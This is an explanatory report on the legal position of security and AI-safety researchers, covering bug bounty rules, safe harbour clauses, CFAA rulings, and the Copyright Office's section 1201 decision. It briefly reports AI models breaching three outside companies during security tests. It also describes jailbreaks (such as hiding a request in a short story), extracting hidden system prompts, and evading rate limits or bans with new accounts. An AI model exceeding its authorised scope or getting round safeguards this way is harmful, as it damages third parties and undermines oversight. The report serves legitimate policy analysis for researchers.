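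Requiring proof is a better filter because it makes reports cheaper to check. If a script that triggers the flaw cuts the cost of checking a report from $200 to $50, a programme where 5 per cent of reports are valid is back to spending $1,000 per valid report. Under its *Code of Conduct*, HackerOne closes reports that lack a proof of concept or rely solely on a video. This rule makes less work for honest researchers than it once did, because AI tools can write the script too. But GitHub wants to see "real exploitation", and sometimes a researcher could show that only by opening a stranger's data. A researcher who stops earlier to stay within the law may have too little proof for the report to count.

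Stenberg wants to charge for bad reports, which amounts to taking a deposit and returning it if the report is valid. A $5 deposit would turn the spammer's average gain of $1.50 into a loss of $3.45, while a researcher who is right half the time would forfeit an average of $2.50 per report. A small deposit could therefore deter spam, but it would exclude people who cannot easily send money abroad. It would also give the organisation a small reason to reject borderline reports, and honest researchers could lose money if the organisation kept deposits for duplicate reports.

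Invitation-only programmes give an organisation the most control, but an outsider who happens to find a serious flaw has no way to report it unless a public channel stays open. GitHub has kept one, with lower rewards.

AI can help with triage by running a reporter's script and checking whether the software crashes. It is riskier to let a model decide which reports to reject just by reading them, because it may accept a flaw that another model made up or dismiss a real but unusual one. A wrongly dismissed flaw may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

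Platforms have also changed their conduct rules. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* makes researchers responsible for what they submit, even if a tool wrote the first draft. Bugcrowd bans accounts that mass-produce reports. It traced some of them to security firms that seemed to be sending thin reports from several accounts to get free feedback from its analysts, so that their AI systems could learn which reports passed.

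Individual programmes are often stricter. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an automated testing tool, used keywords to sort the rules of 590 programmes. It found that 131 banned automated tools, 198 discouraged or limited them, 259 did not mention them, and two expressly allowed them. Keyword matching can misread a policy, and some bans may be aimed at high-speed scanners rather than AI. Still, few programmes clearly permit such tools, which restricts only the developers who follow the rules.

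All these filters are much better at stopping false reports than at reducing the work that true ones create. To reduce that work, maintainers need more people or finished fixes. Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers. Google has started sending maintainers AI-written patches along with the flaws its automated testing finds, according to its *From finding to fixing*. Patches help, but someone still has to review them. Most of the fixes for the 45 findings sent to curl needed human work, even though several reports came with a patch.

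### Reports of harmful AI behaviour

Reports of harmful AI behaviour would probably cost more to check, because they take more judgement. In the travel company example, the assistant gave smuggling advice in response to a short story in four attempts out of fifty. An analyst who tried the same story 20 times would have a 19 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 36 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the advice at least once. A developer can automate those attempts cheaply, but someone still has to decide whether the answers are dangerous. If expert review doubles the cost of checking a report to $400, and 5 per cent of reports are valid, each valid report costs $8,000 to find.

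Scope rules add more work. An early 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful answers that were already available online, so an analyst had to search for the same information elsewhere before accepting a report. GitHub treats unexpected output from a language model as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the model untrusted material, so it could reject a report that describes such behaviour accurately.

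True reports could also pile up faster, because a model can write hundreds of variations on the airport story and a new filter might stop only some of them.

Reputation thresholds also suit this work badly, because a high Signal score shows skill at finding software bugs. A pharmacist who notices an AI assistant recommending a dangerous dose may be well qualified to judge the harm but is unlikely to have a score.

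## What a company's promise not to sue covers

The terms of a bug bounty need to state what the company permits and what it will do if a researcher makes a mistake, but many early programmes stated neither. In 2018 the legal scholar Amit Elazari reviewed the terms of bounty programmes and argued that they often left researchers with most of the legal risk.

Some programmes never stated that testing was authorised. Others told hunters to obey all applicable laws, which is little help when a test's legality depends on whether the company has permitted it. A programme might also hold hunters to the company's general terms of service, which could ban the methods that the bounty invited, such as taking software apart to see how it works. Hunters couldn't negotiate the terms, because the company wrote them and taking part meant accepting them.

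A company has little to gain from suing someone who reports a flaw, but these gaps still mattered, especially when a report embarrassed the company and the hunter had to depend on its goodwill. Elazari proposed standard wording that hunters would recognise from one programme to the next. She and Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, led the effort to write it.

### DJI's terms came after the report

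In August 2017, the drone maker DJI announced a bounty with rewards of $100 to $30,000, but it had not yet published full terms. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, found that DJI's developers had left secret keys in public code on GitHub. The keys gave access to online storage that held customers' flight logs, passports and driving licences. Finisterre asked whether DJI's servers were in scope, and the company said they were. He sent a 31-page report, and DJI told him he had earned the top reward.

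To collect the money, he had to sign an agreement he had not seen before doing the work. By his account, it restricted what he could say and gave him no protection against a lawsuit. During the negotiations, DJI also demanded by letter that he delete the data and raised the possibility of a CFAA claim. Lawyers told him that even the final version of the agreement was very risky to sign. He turned down the $30,000 and published his account that November. DJI described the access to its server as unauthorised and said he had refused terms designed to protect confidential data and allow time for a fix.

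DJI had good reason to want an agreement with Finisterre, who had seen its customers' identity documents. But by the time DJI sent him one, he had already done everything it might sue him for, so he could no longer avoid the risk by deciding not to take part.

In its guidance, HackerOne now warns clients that researchers who accept the terms only when they submit a report cannot be sure that the terms protect the testing they did beforehand.

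### The Gold Standard, clause by clause

HackerOne launched a standard promise, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, in November 2022. The travel search company KAYAK, the software company GitLab and Yahoo were among the first to adopt it. In survey results that HackerOne (2022) published at the launch, more than half of hackers said they had found a vulnerability and not reported it, and 12 per cent blamed threatening legal language. Companies originally had to opt in to the statement, but new programmes on the platform now include it unless they opt out. HackerOne updated its guidance from 1 January 2026, adding a separate statement for research on AI behaviour and keeping the 2022 definition of good faith.

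That definition has three parts. A researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. She must also use what she learns primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. A careful test that goes wrong can still qualify, because the work only has to be "designed" to avoid harm. The word "primarily" means that a researcher who also wants the bounty can qualify too.

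A company that adopts HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* declares this research to be "authorized activity", which is more than a promise not to sue. diostatus (2026), an audit of how 100 American companies handle vulnerability reports, found that Walmart promises not to sue researchers who follow its policy but does not expressly authorise their testing. A researcher could hold Walmart to that promise, but if a prosecutor considered charging her, she would find it harder to show that she had permission. Walmart also promises not to suspend or close researchers' accounts, a protection the Gold Standard does not include.

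The company also agrees not to bring legal action against the researcher or report her for bypassing the technological measures that protect the applications in scope. This addresses liability under section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks. If the travel company adopted the statement, the researcher could decrypt its phone app without fear of a claim from the company. If the app contained another firm's encrypted mapping software, that firm could still sue her for breaking its lock.

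Another clause waives any part of the company's terms of service or acceptable use policy that conflicts with good-faith research. Without it, a company could authorise a test under anti-hacking law and still sue for breach of contract if its website terms ban automated tools. The researcher still has to follow the rest of the company's rules.

If someone else sues, the company will "take steps to make known" that the work was good-faith research. Its statement could be valuable evidence, but the company does not agree to pay for a lawyer or any damages. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports a similar commitment in the AI version to support researchers when third parties bring claims over authorised work.

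All of these promises apply only if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the programme's guidelines, including its scope, and the programme is active. Several programmes closed or paused in 2026. Someone who keeps testing after a programme closes may no longer have permission, even if she still has the old page open in her browser.

The statement does not specify who decides whether research was in good faith. HackerOne's guidance says a company should not decide this alone, the two sides should look to common practice if they cannot agree, and a company cannot withdraw protection retroactively. These safeguards would have helped Finisterre, but they are not in the statement that companies adopt, so a researcher would have to persuade a court to read them into it.

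### IBM's stricter version

IBM's policy (IBM, 2025) uses most of the Gold Standard's wording but adds conditions. Researchers must avoid harm to individuals, the public "and IBM". An accurate report can cost a company money and embarrass it, so IBM could use the extra words to argue against a researcher whose work hurt nobody else. That argument would not be strong, because IBM asks only that the method be designed to avoid harm.

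A more important difference is how closely the researcher has to follow the rules. The Gold Standard protects someone who makes a good-faith effort to comply, while IBM's promise applies "if you comply with this policy". Suppose a researcher reasonably expects a test to be harmless, but it slows a website for ten minutes. Under the Gold Standard, she could point to the care she took. IBM does not authorise tests that impair access to a system, so she may have accidentally lost IBM's protection.

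GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* and its fuller safe harbour terms are more forgiving. GitHub promises not to take action over "accidental or good faith violations" of its policy. It also names the laws under which it authorises the work, including the CFAA, the DMCA and California's computer crime statute. The Gold Standard names no laws, and its general wording is easier to use in other countries, but naming the statutes leaves less room for dispute in an American court.

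IBM also requires researchers to give it a reasonable time, "as defined by IBM", to fix a flaw before they publish, and recommends waiting until at least 30 days after the fix is publicly available. Because the policy sets no final deadline, a slow repair could delay publication indefinitely. The usual 90-day limit in coordinated disclosure exists partly to prevent this. The Gold Standard leaves the timing to each programme's guidelines, which may be just as restrictive.

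IBM tells researchers fairly precisely what to avoid. They may not flood a network, trick staff, enter offices or copy data out of a system, and they must stop testing once they confirm a flaw or come across sensitive data. IBM does not mention digital locks, but its promise not to pursue or recommend legal action related to the research should cover claims over bypassing them. Like HackerOne's clients, IBM waives conflicting terms and will make it known that it authorised the research if a third party sues.

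### Why authorisation matters in American law

*Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023) lists seven categories of conduct that the CFAA covers, and most of them depend on whether the person had permission to use the computer. Clear authorisation therefore removes something a prosecutor or private plaintiff would have to prove. It matters most where the statute is unclear. Courts have disagreed for years, for example, about whether someone who breaks a website's rules loses permission to use it.

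That disagreement was a problem for Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University who wanted to find out whether hiring sites discriminate by race, gender or age when they rank candidates. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and post fictitious jobs on sites including LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor. They would pay any fees and state in each profile and advert that the person or job was not real. The plan still broke the sites' terms, which prohibited false information or fake accounts.

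In 2016, they joined two other researchers and a journalism group in suing the government, arguing that the threat of prosecution under the CFAA violated their right to free speech. The government replied that the threat was not credible, but the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not "impossible". Mislove said that exposing his students to that risk worried him greatly.

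In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that the planned research was not a crime under the CFAA. Judge John Bates held that a person accesses a computer without authorisation only by getting past a barrier that checks who they are, such as a password. He rejected the government's argument that a home page notice making entry conditional on accepting the terms would be a sufficient barrier. He reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and go largely unread, so they do not give people fair warning of a crime. If breaking them were criminal, he added, website owners could decide what counts as a crime. He also relied on the principle that courts should read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly.

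Because the research was legal under this reading, Bates dismissed the case without deciding the free speech question. The ruling helped the researchers, but a district court's reading does not bind other courts, and Bates noted that breaking a site's terms may still have civil consequences. He also left open whether a company could withdraw permission by sending a letter to a particular person.

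The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA nationwide the following year in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a number plate in exchange for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He used his own valid login but broke his department's rules on what the database could be used for. Prosecutors charged him with a felony under the CFAA.

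The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that someone who is allowed to obtain information for one purpose does not break the CFAA by obtaining it for another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. A person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it, whatever their reason. Barrett warned that the government's reading would have criminalised a "breathtaking amount" of ordinary computer use, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

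The ruling also helps in civil cases, which use the same definition. But the Court did not decide whether a gate has to be technical or whether a contract can also close one. It is also unclear where the gate was when the travel company's site let any logged-in customer open any booking. The researcher could argue that nothing closed off the second booking. The company could answer that logins exist to separate customers, and that a gate still counts if it is faulty. If the company authorised the test in advance, the two sides don't have to settle this question.

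### The Justice Department's policy

The Justice Department's May 2022 policy took its definition of good-faith research from a 2021 recommendation by the head of the US Copyright Office, and HackerOne used the same wording in its Gold Standard six months after the policy. A company that adopts the Gold Standard therefore applies much the same test to a researcher as a federal prosecutor would.

Prosecutors must consult the Department of Justice's computer crime section before they bring CFAA charges. If the section recommends against a case, they must tell the Deputy Attorney General, and sometimes get approval, before going ahead, according to the department's announcement. These steps make it less likely that one zealous prosecutor will charge a researcher.

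The policy also helps people whose research is not about security. Wilson and Mislove were looking for discrimination, which is not "a security flaw or vulnerability", so the instruction on good-faith research would not have protected them. But the department separately says that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites does not by itself justify federal charges. Researchers who use fake profiles to test an algorithm for bias can rely on that part of the policy, although the website can still sue them or close their accounts.

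The Department of Justice is stricter about other people's data. Its charging policy includes the example of a customer who may use only their own account on a web service but gets into someone else's. Prosecutors can bring that case even if the security measures failed to stop the intruder. The researcher in the travel example was wise to use two accounts of her own. If she had opened a stranger's booking, she would have had to rely on the exception for good-faith research, which depends on a prosecutor's view of her intent.

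Once a company has clearly told someone in writing to stop, and the person has received and understood the message, the department will treat any further access as unauthorised. A researcher who gets such a message should stop testing, even if she thinks the company is breaking its own safe harbour.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the US Department of Justice's new policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) but thought it did not go far enough. In *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), the group pointed out that the policy did not bind courts and that a future administration could rescind it.

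The policy has so far survived a change of administration. It is still in the Justice Manual, the department's rulebook for its lawyers, with the same definition of good faith, although the department has archived the 2022 press release. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) quoted the policy from the department's website in October 2026 as the current standard for prosecutions.

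### Uber's payment to intruders

In late 2016 two men used stolen passwords to get into Uber's private code, where they found a key to its online storage. They used the key to download data on 57 million passengers and drivers, then demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally paid no more than $10,000. It also had them sign non-disclosure agreements which falsely stated that they had not taken or stored any data.

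The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, did not tell the agency about the new one. Uber disclosed the new breach in November 2017, after a new chief executive had taken over. The intruders pleaded guilty in 2019. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and the judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.

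Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreements had retroactively authorised the intruders' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this in March 2025 and upheld the conviction. The CFAA's test is whether people have permission when they enter a system.

Under that rule, even honest researchers need authorisation before they start. A company that receives an uninvited report can agree not to sue, but it cannot change whether the researcher had permission at the time of the testing. Its support may still persuade a prosecutor not to pursue the matter.

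No reasonable safe harbour would have protected the Uber intruders. They took far more data than they needed to prove the flaw, and HackerOne gives extortion as its example of research that is not in good faith. According to written evidence on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, criminals normally gain nothing by joining a bounty programme, but that is true only if companies refuse to pay ransoms through their programmes.

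The case also shows that a company can't always decide for itself what counts as a breach. Regulators and courts decide whether it must notify its customers, and they can look at what happened to the data regardless of how the company describes the incident. IBM's policy states that good-faith research "shall not be considered a data breach", and HackerOne suggests that clear authorisation may help to separate research from breaches that a company must report. Both positions are reasonable when a researcher has seen one record and deleted it.

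### What a company cannot promise

A company can give up its own claims and grant permission to use its own systems, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Its authorisation should make a conviction under the CFAA much less likely, since the prosecutor would have to prove that the researcher lacked permission. But the researcher might still have to hire a lawyer and hand over her computers before anyone accepted that she had permission. State prosecutors do not have to follow the Justice Department's policy, and the EFF notes that some state laws are broader than the CFAA.

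A researcher who tests an American company's servers from another country may have to comply with both countries' laws. A foreign court may well give weight to the company's consent, but it will apply its own rules on who can consent and to what. HackerOne says that the Gold Standard follows recommendations from the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, but such recommendations do not bind judges.

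Third parties are the most common difficulty, because few companies run everything themselves. A website may use one firm's servers, another's payment system and a third's customer support software, and a researcher cannot always tell which firm runs which part. The Gold Standard warns that the company cannot authorise research on third-party infrastructure. GitHub gives a similar warning, but also promises not to share a researcher's name or contact details with a third party without written permission, which makes it harder for another company to sue.

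Under HackerOne's customer terms, a client that asks for tests on another firm's software or systems must already hold the necessary rights. A researcher rarely sees the agreements that grant those rights and has to trust that they exist. When she is unsure who owns a system, the safest course is to ask before testing it and keep the written answer.

AI developers face the same limit when they test their own models. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside companies during security tests (Masnick 2026, *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might.*). Anthropic's permission to run the tests did not cover those companies' computers.

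## The petition for a copyright exemption for AI research

A company that adopts a safe harbour can waive its own claims over the breaking of digital locks, but a researcher without such a promise needs a legal exemption. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption for research into bias in AI models. The Office refused in October 2024, largely because it thought that section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks, did not prohibit the research.

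### How section 1201 works

In 1998, to discourage digital piracy, Congress banned circumventing any technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the statutory definitions set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a measure controls access if reaching the work ordinarily requires applying information, a process or a treatment with the copyright owner's authority. A password is the standard example. Circumventing a measure means decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without the owner's authority.

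Neither definition requires copying. Software counts as a literary work in copyright law, so a driver who bypasses the digital lock on her own car's software to check the brakes may violate section 1201.

Congress expected the ban to obstruct some lawful uses, so it added a "fail-safe" mechanism. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register must first consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

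Petitioners have to show that copyrighted works are involved, that their intended use is probably not infringing, that section 1201 prevents that use, and that the resulting harm is happening or likely within three years. The Copyright Office does not resolve doubts in their favour when the law on fair use is unclear.

An exemption covers only the act of breaking a digital lock. The Librarian of Congress cannot legalise the sale of tools for doing so, or release anyone from a contract or from other laws such as the CFAA.

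### What the security exemption leaves out

Security researchers won a general exemption in 2015, after several rounds of petitions. It was limited to a list of device types until the Librarian of Congress dropped the list in 2018. The exemption now applies to software on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a system whose owner or operator has authorised the work.

A researcher may break the lock "solely" for good-faith security research. Some researchers worried that this word excluded anyone who was paid or published a paper. In 2021 the Office kept the word because it saw no evidence that the word deterred research. Harley Geiger, founder of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on security research law, later recalled that the Office had also clarified that researchers could be employed and publish academic work.

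The more serious limit for AI testing is that the research must concern "a security flaw or vulnerability", the same phrase as in the Justice Department's policy. Suppose the travel company's phone app contains an encrypted AI assistant that runs on the phone. The exemption lets a researcher decrypt her own copy to find out whether a thief could extract passport numbers, but it may not protect her if she decrypts the same copy to find out whether the assistant gives worse help to customers with foreign names.

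### A broader request

Weiss asked for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models solely to research their biases. He did not propose legal wording or take part in the hearing. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy supported the petition and expanded it. Amit Elazari, OpenPolicy's co-founder and chief executive, had earlier criticised the legal terms of bug bounties.

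These groups also wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs, such as synthetic images of child abuse. The Council adapted its draft from the security exemption. The draft covered computer programs on a lawfully acquired machine "on which an AI system operates", or on a system whose owner or operator had authorised the work, and permitted circumvention solely for good-faith "AI alignment research". A group of academics including Shayne Longpre supported the draft but replaced "alignment" with "trustworthiness", which they considered a broader and more common term.

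The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner both wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of such research. NTIA went further and recommended an exemption.

### The rights holders' objections

The Office held an online hearing on 17 April 2024. The opponents represented film, music, games and news companies, app developers, and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Their main objection was that the draft was too broad. Steven Englund, a lawyer for several of the trade associations, argued that so many products contain AI that the exemption could let people bypass the locks on video games or the logins of streaming services that use AI to recommend songs.

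Michael Ayers, who represented the Blu-ray licensing body, asked about a disc player that uses AI to sharpen old films. According to the transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), Geiger called this "a terrific example" of research the exemption should allow, because the tool might work less well on people of some races. He said testing for this would not violate copyright, but his answer also supported Ayers's concern, since the test might involve breaking the discs' encryption.

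Longpre said that his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had considered testing a developer's systems and emailed the company about its terms, but got no reply. Morgan Reed, president of the app developers' association, suggested that researchers could solve such problems through better contacts in the industry. Longpre answered that companies with one or two people reading these emails could not deal with thousands of researchers.

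Englund's objection to Longpre's evidence was harder to answer. More than 350 people had signed an open letter about the risks of independent AI research, but Englund said he had searched it for any mention of section 1201 and found only complaints about terms of service. The Copyright Office cannot protect anyone from a claim for breach of contract.

Earlier in the hearing, Kevin Li of NTIA had asked whether using a jailbreak prompt to reveal information about an AI system would violate section 1201. Geiger, who wanted to make the research safer, argued that it could. David Taylor, who represented the DVD licensing body and opposed the exemption, thought it would not. He compared a jailbreak to a cheat in a video game, which changes how the game behaves but does not unlock it. Geiger replied that if jailbreaking was not circumvention, the Office should "clarify in writing".

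### Why the Register refused

In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption. She first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that developers run on their own computers and offer online, because the supporters had given no example of section 1201 obstructing research on a device or on a model that anyone can download. She found that research on these systems was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. The petition failed because the supporters had not shown that section 1201 was causing their difficulties.

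Even without section 1201, a developer could close an account, limit how much a customer uses a model, or change the model halfway through a study. Perlmutter quoted a warning by Longpre and his co-authors that legal safe harbours "still do not prevent account suspensions". They were arguing that developers should offer additional protection, but the warning also supported her view that an exemption would not solve the problem.

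She also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. Her reasoning differed for each of the three barriers they had described.

A researcher who hacked past a login could violate section 1201, because a login controls access to a work. But the petition's supporters described researchers who lost an account and then opened another with a different email address or credit card, or borrowed a colleague's account. These researchers enter a valid password, and the login system works as its designers intended. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission. Perlmutter added that she was not approving the practice, which may still break the developer's terms.

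A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. Users who reach it have to wait, not supply a password or key, so Perlmutter concluded that it does not control access in the statutory sense. Researchers often stay within the limit by writing a program that pauses for longer after each error message, a method OpenAI's own documentation explains. Others switch between internet addresses. Perlmutter thought this was probably also lawful under section 1201, citing a 2016 case in which a website had blocked traffic from certain internet providers but remained open through others.

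**Jailbreak prompts.** Developers restrict a model's answers with filters, hidden instructions and extra training. Users need no key to get past these safeguards, because an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts will produce an answer. Even if the safeguards did control access, Perlmutter saw no evidence that a jailbreak disables them. When the researcher in the travel example hides her question about airport security in a short story, the system processes the story like any other message. Users can also get past safeguards without trying. One study that the supporters cited found that OpenAI's filters missed 60 per cent of phishing-related content when nobody was attacking them.

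Perlmutter reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on their own data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer doesn't intend it to, so she thought the safeguards were unlikely to count as an effective access control.

The supporters had no example of a researcher abandoning a project because of section 1201. In one of their stronger cases, the image-generation company Midjourney had banned a researcher who was studying whether its model reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished the work, and the Office found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. Researchers may fear a law that nobody has yet used against them, but Perlmutter wanted either an example of abandoned work or a sound legal reason for the fear, and she found neither.

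### Where NTIA disagreed

NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about new accounts and rate limits, but not about every jailbreak. Many AI systems have a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions from the developer. A travel company, for example, might tell its assistant to recommend certain hotels and never to reveal that instruction. NTIA argued that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract those instructions has bypassed a measure that controlled access to them.

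Perlmutter replied that jailbreaking, as the supporters had described it, was still unlikely to be circumvention. Her reasoning is less convincing for jailbreaks that reveal hidden text than for those that produce harmful answers, because ordinary prompts give a user access to the assistant but not to the hidden text, which may itself be copyrighted. Perlmutter could still argue that the jailbreak disables nothing, but the statute also covers "avoiding" a measure, and a court might decide that a cleverly worded question does that.

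NTIA also suggested reading the existing security exemption more broadly, so that a tendency to produce biased answers could count as a security flaw. Perlmutter declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and the evidence might not have supported expanding it. The exemption would still have required a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, and the researchers had neither when they tested a chatbot against the developer's wishes.

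For AI research, NTIA wanted to remove this condition. Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about authorising people to use servers they had no legal right to access. Running large models is expensive, and she thought unauthorised testing might affect companies' ability to offer free or cheap services. This objection is weaker when researchers pay for their accounts, and Longpre said the ones he knew did.

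The Librarian accepted all of Perlmutter's recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

### A partial win for researchers

Although the Copyright Office refused the exemption, its supporters got part of what they wanted. Geiger had asked the Office to say so in writing if it found that jailbreaking was not circumvention, and it produced a detailed statement that also covered new accounts and rate limits. A researcher who receives a threatening letter about any of these can now quote the Office in reply.

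An exemption might have increased the legal risk for some researchers. Perlmutter warned that it could imply that any use outside its terms was illegal. A company might then have argued that a tester who failed to meet one of the conditions had broken the law, even though section 1201 probably did not apply to her.

However, her opinion does not bind the courts, and she limited it to the evidence before her. Companies also continue to test how far section 1201 reaches online. Google sued SerpApi, a company that automatically copies Google's search results. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile, as Techdirt reported. Reddit has brought a similar suit against SerpApi and others. Neither case involves safety research, but an academic facing such a claim would have to pay for a defence even if they won.

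The clearest remaining gap is research on AI inside locked devices. Perlmutter's reasoning about valid passwords and ordinary prompts does not help the researcher who decrypts the travel app to test its assistant for bias, because decryption is circumvention under the statute. The security exemption may not cover bias testing.

### The 2027 round

The U.S. Copyright Office began the next round in June 2026 and accepted petitions until 24 August. On 28 October it proposed to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will review in full because opponents raised substantial objections. It grouped the contested renewal and the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

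The Copyright Office intends to renew the exemption for good-faith security research in its current form, so its wording will still refer to security flaws. Protection for other AI research would require a new or expanded exemption. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, counts 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and describes six of the ten classes. These six concern captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None is about testing AI for harmful behaviour, and Gayed does not identify the other four, so it is unclear whether anyone has renewed the request Weiss made in 2023.

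The Office does plan to keep two exemptions that help some researchers build AI models. They allow academics at nonprofit institutions to break the digital locks on films and e-books to analyse them in bulk. Gayed quotes the Office confirming that this includes compiling data sets to train AI. The exemptions do not cover testing a company's finished model.

Supporters of the proposed exemptions must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and final replies are due on 22 March. If one of the unnamed classes covers AI research, its supporters will need evidence that Weiss's supporters lacked, such as a project that a university's lawyers stopped because of section 1201, or a bias test that required breaking a device's encryption. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, and anyone who missed the August deadline must wait for the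 next round to propose a new exemption.

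## Countries that protect researchers by statute

A company's safe harbour covers only that company's systems, and the American charging policy guides only federal prosecutors. A few countries have instead changed their criminal law so that a researcher who tests a system in good faith can avoid punishment even without the owner's consent. Belgium has had such a rule since 15 February 2023, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025). Portugal's took effect on 3 April 2026, according to Garrigues' *new legal framework for cibersecurity*.

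### Belgium and Portugal

Belgium's 2023 rules required researchers to report vulnerabilities "as soon as possible", according to PortSwigger's *New legal protections for security researchers could be the strongest*. A law of April 2024 kept the original conditions and made them more precise. In *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB*, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium explains how it applies them.

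Portugal added Article 8.º-A to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) says the new provision can excuse unauthorised access and data interception. The table compares the main conditions.

| | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No intent to defraud or harm | Solely to find flaws the researcher did not create, and to improve security by disclosing them |
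| Proportionality | Only what is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the flaw | Only what is necessary to find the flaw, without disrupting the service or damaging data |
| Reporting deadline | First notice within 24 hours and full report within 72, to the organisation and the CCB | Immediately, to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre |
| Confidentiality | No publication without the CCB's agreement | Data stays confidential, and the researcher deletes it within 10 days of the fix |
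| Payment | Only if the organisation agreed to it beforehand | No financial gain beyond normal professional pay |

Both countries also rule out phishing, password theft, malicious software and attacks that flood a system with traffic.

Suppose the travel company has no bounty and no disclosure policy. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the researcher finds the booking flaw using her own two accounts, and she stops as soon as her second booking appears. In Belgium, both reporting deadlines run from the discovery. She must send the company and the CCB a short notice by 6 p.m. on Saturday, and her full report, with the steps to reproduce the flaw, is due by 6 p.m. on Monday. Portugal requires immediate reporting but sets no number of hours. A researcher who first reported the flaw on Monday would struggle to show that she had done so immediately. If she reports on time, she should be protected in both countries,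 because she looked only at her own record and disrupted nothing.

She could easily lose that protection. If she opened a stranger's booking to make her report more convincing, she would be doing more than necessary, since her own accounts had already proved the flaw. If she asked the company for €500, the CCB could treat the request as an attempt to make money from the flaw, and a Portuguese court might decide that she had sought financial gain. Publishing after the customary 90 days would also break the Belgian rules unless the CCB had agreed. Like IBM's policy, those rules set no date after which she may publish without agreement.

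The Belgian procedure requires a researcher to tell the authorities what she did before she knows whether the law protects her. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB) and the public prosecutor's office then examine whether she met the conditions. The CCB advises researchers to keep logs of their work and, where possible, to identify themselves to the organisation while they test. It will keep a researcher's identity confidential if she asks, but only if she met the conditions.

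Researchers need a written agreement to test some systems, including those of the courts, the police, the intelligence services and the main nuclear sites. The law also gives no protection abroad, so if the travel company rents servers in Ireland, the researcher may need a defence under Irish law as well.

DLA Piper (2023) asked what "necessary" and "proportionate" meant under the original rules, and what would happen to civil liability. The CCB has since answered much of the first question by listing acceptable and excessive methods. On civil liability, it says that people who report a flaw they learned of through their work incur no liability for passing on the necessary information. That protects the report itself, but it is less clear that it would stop the travel company from suing over the cost of investigating the test.

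### Germany's draft and Britain's promise

Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in November 2024 to protect security researchers. Access to a system would not count as unauthorised if the researcher intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone responsible, such as the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity agency. The access also had to be necessary to find the flaw. The draft set no deadline in hours for reporting. The governing coalition collapsed in the same week, and parliament did not pass the draft before the February 2025 election. The next coalition's programme again promised legal certainty for security research.

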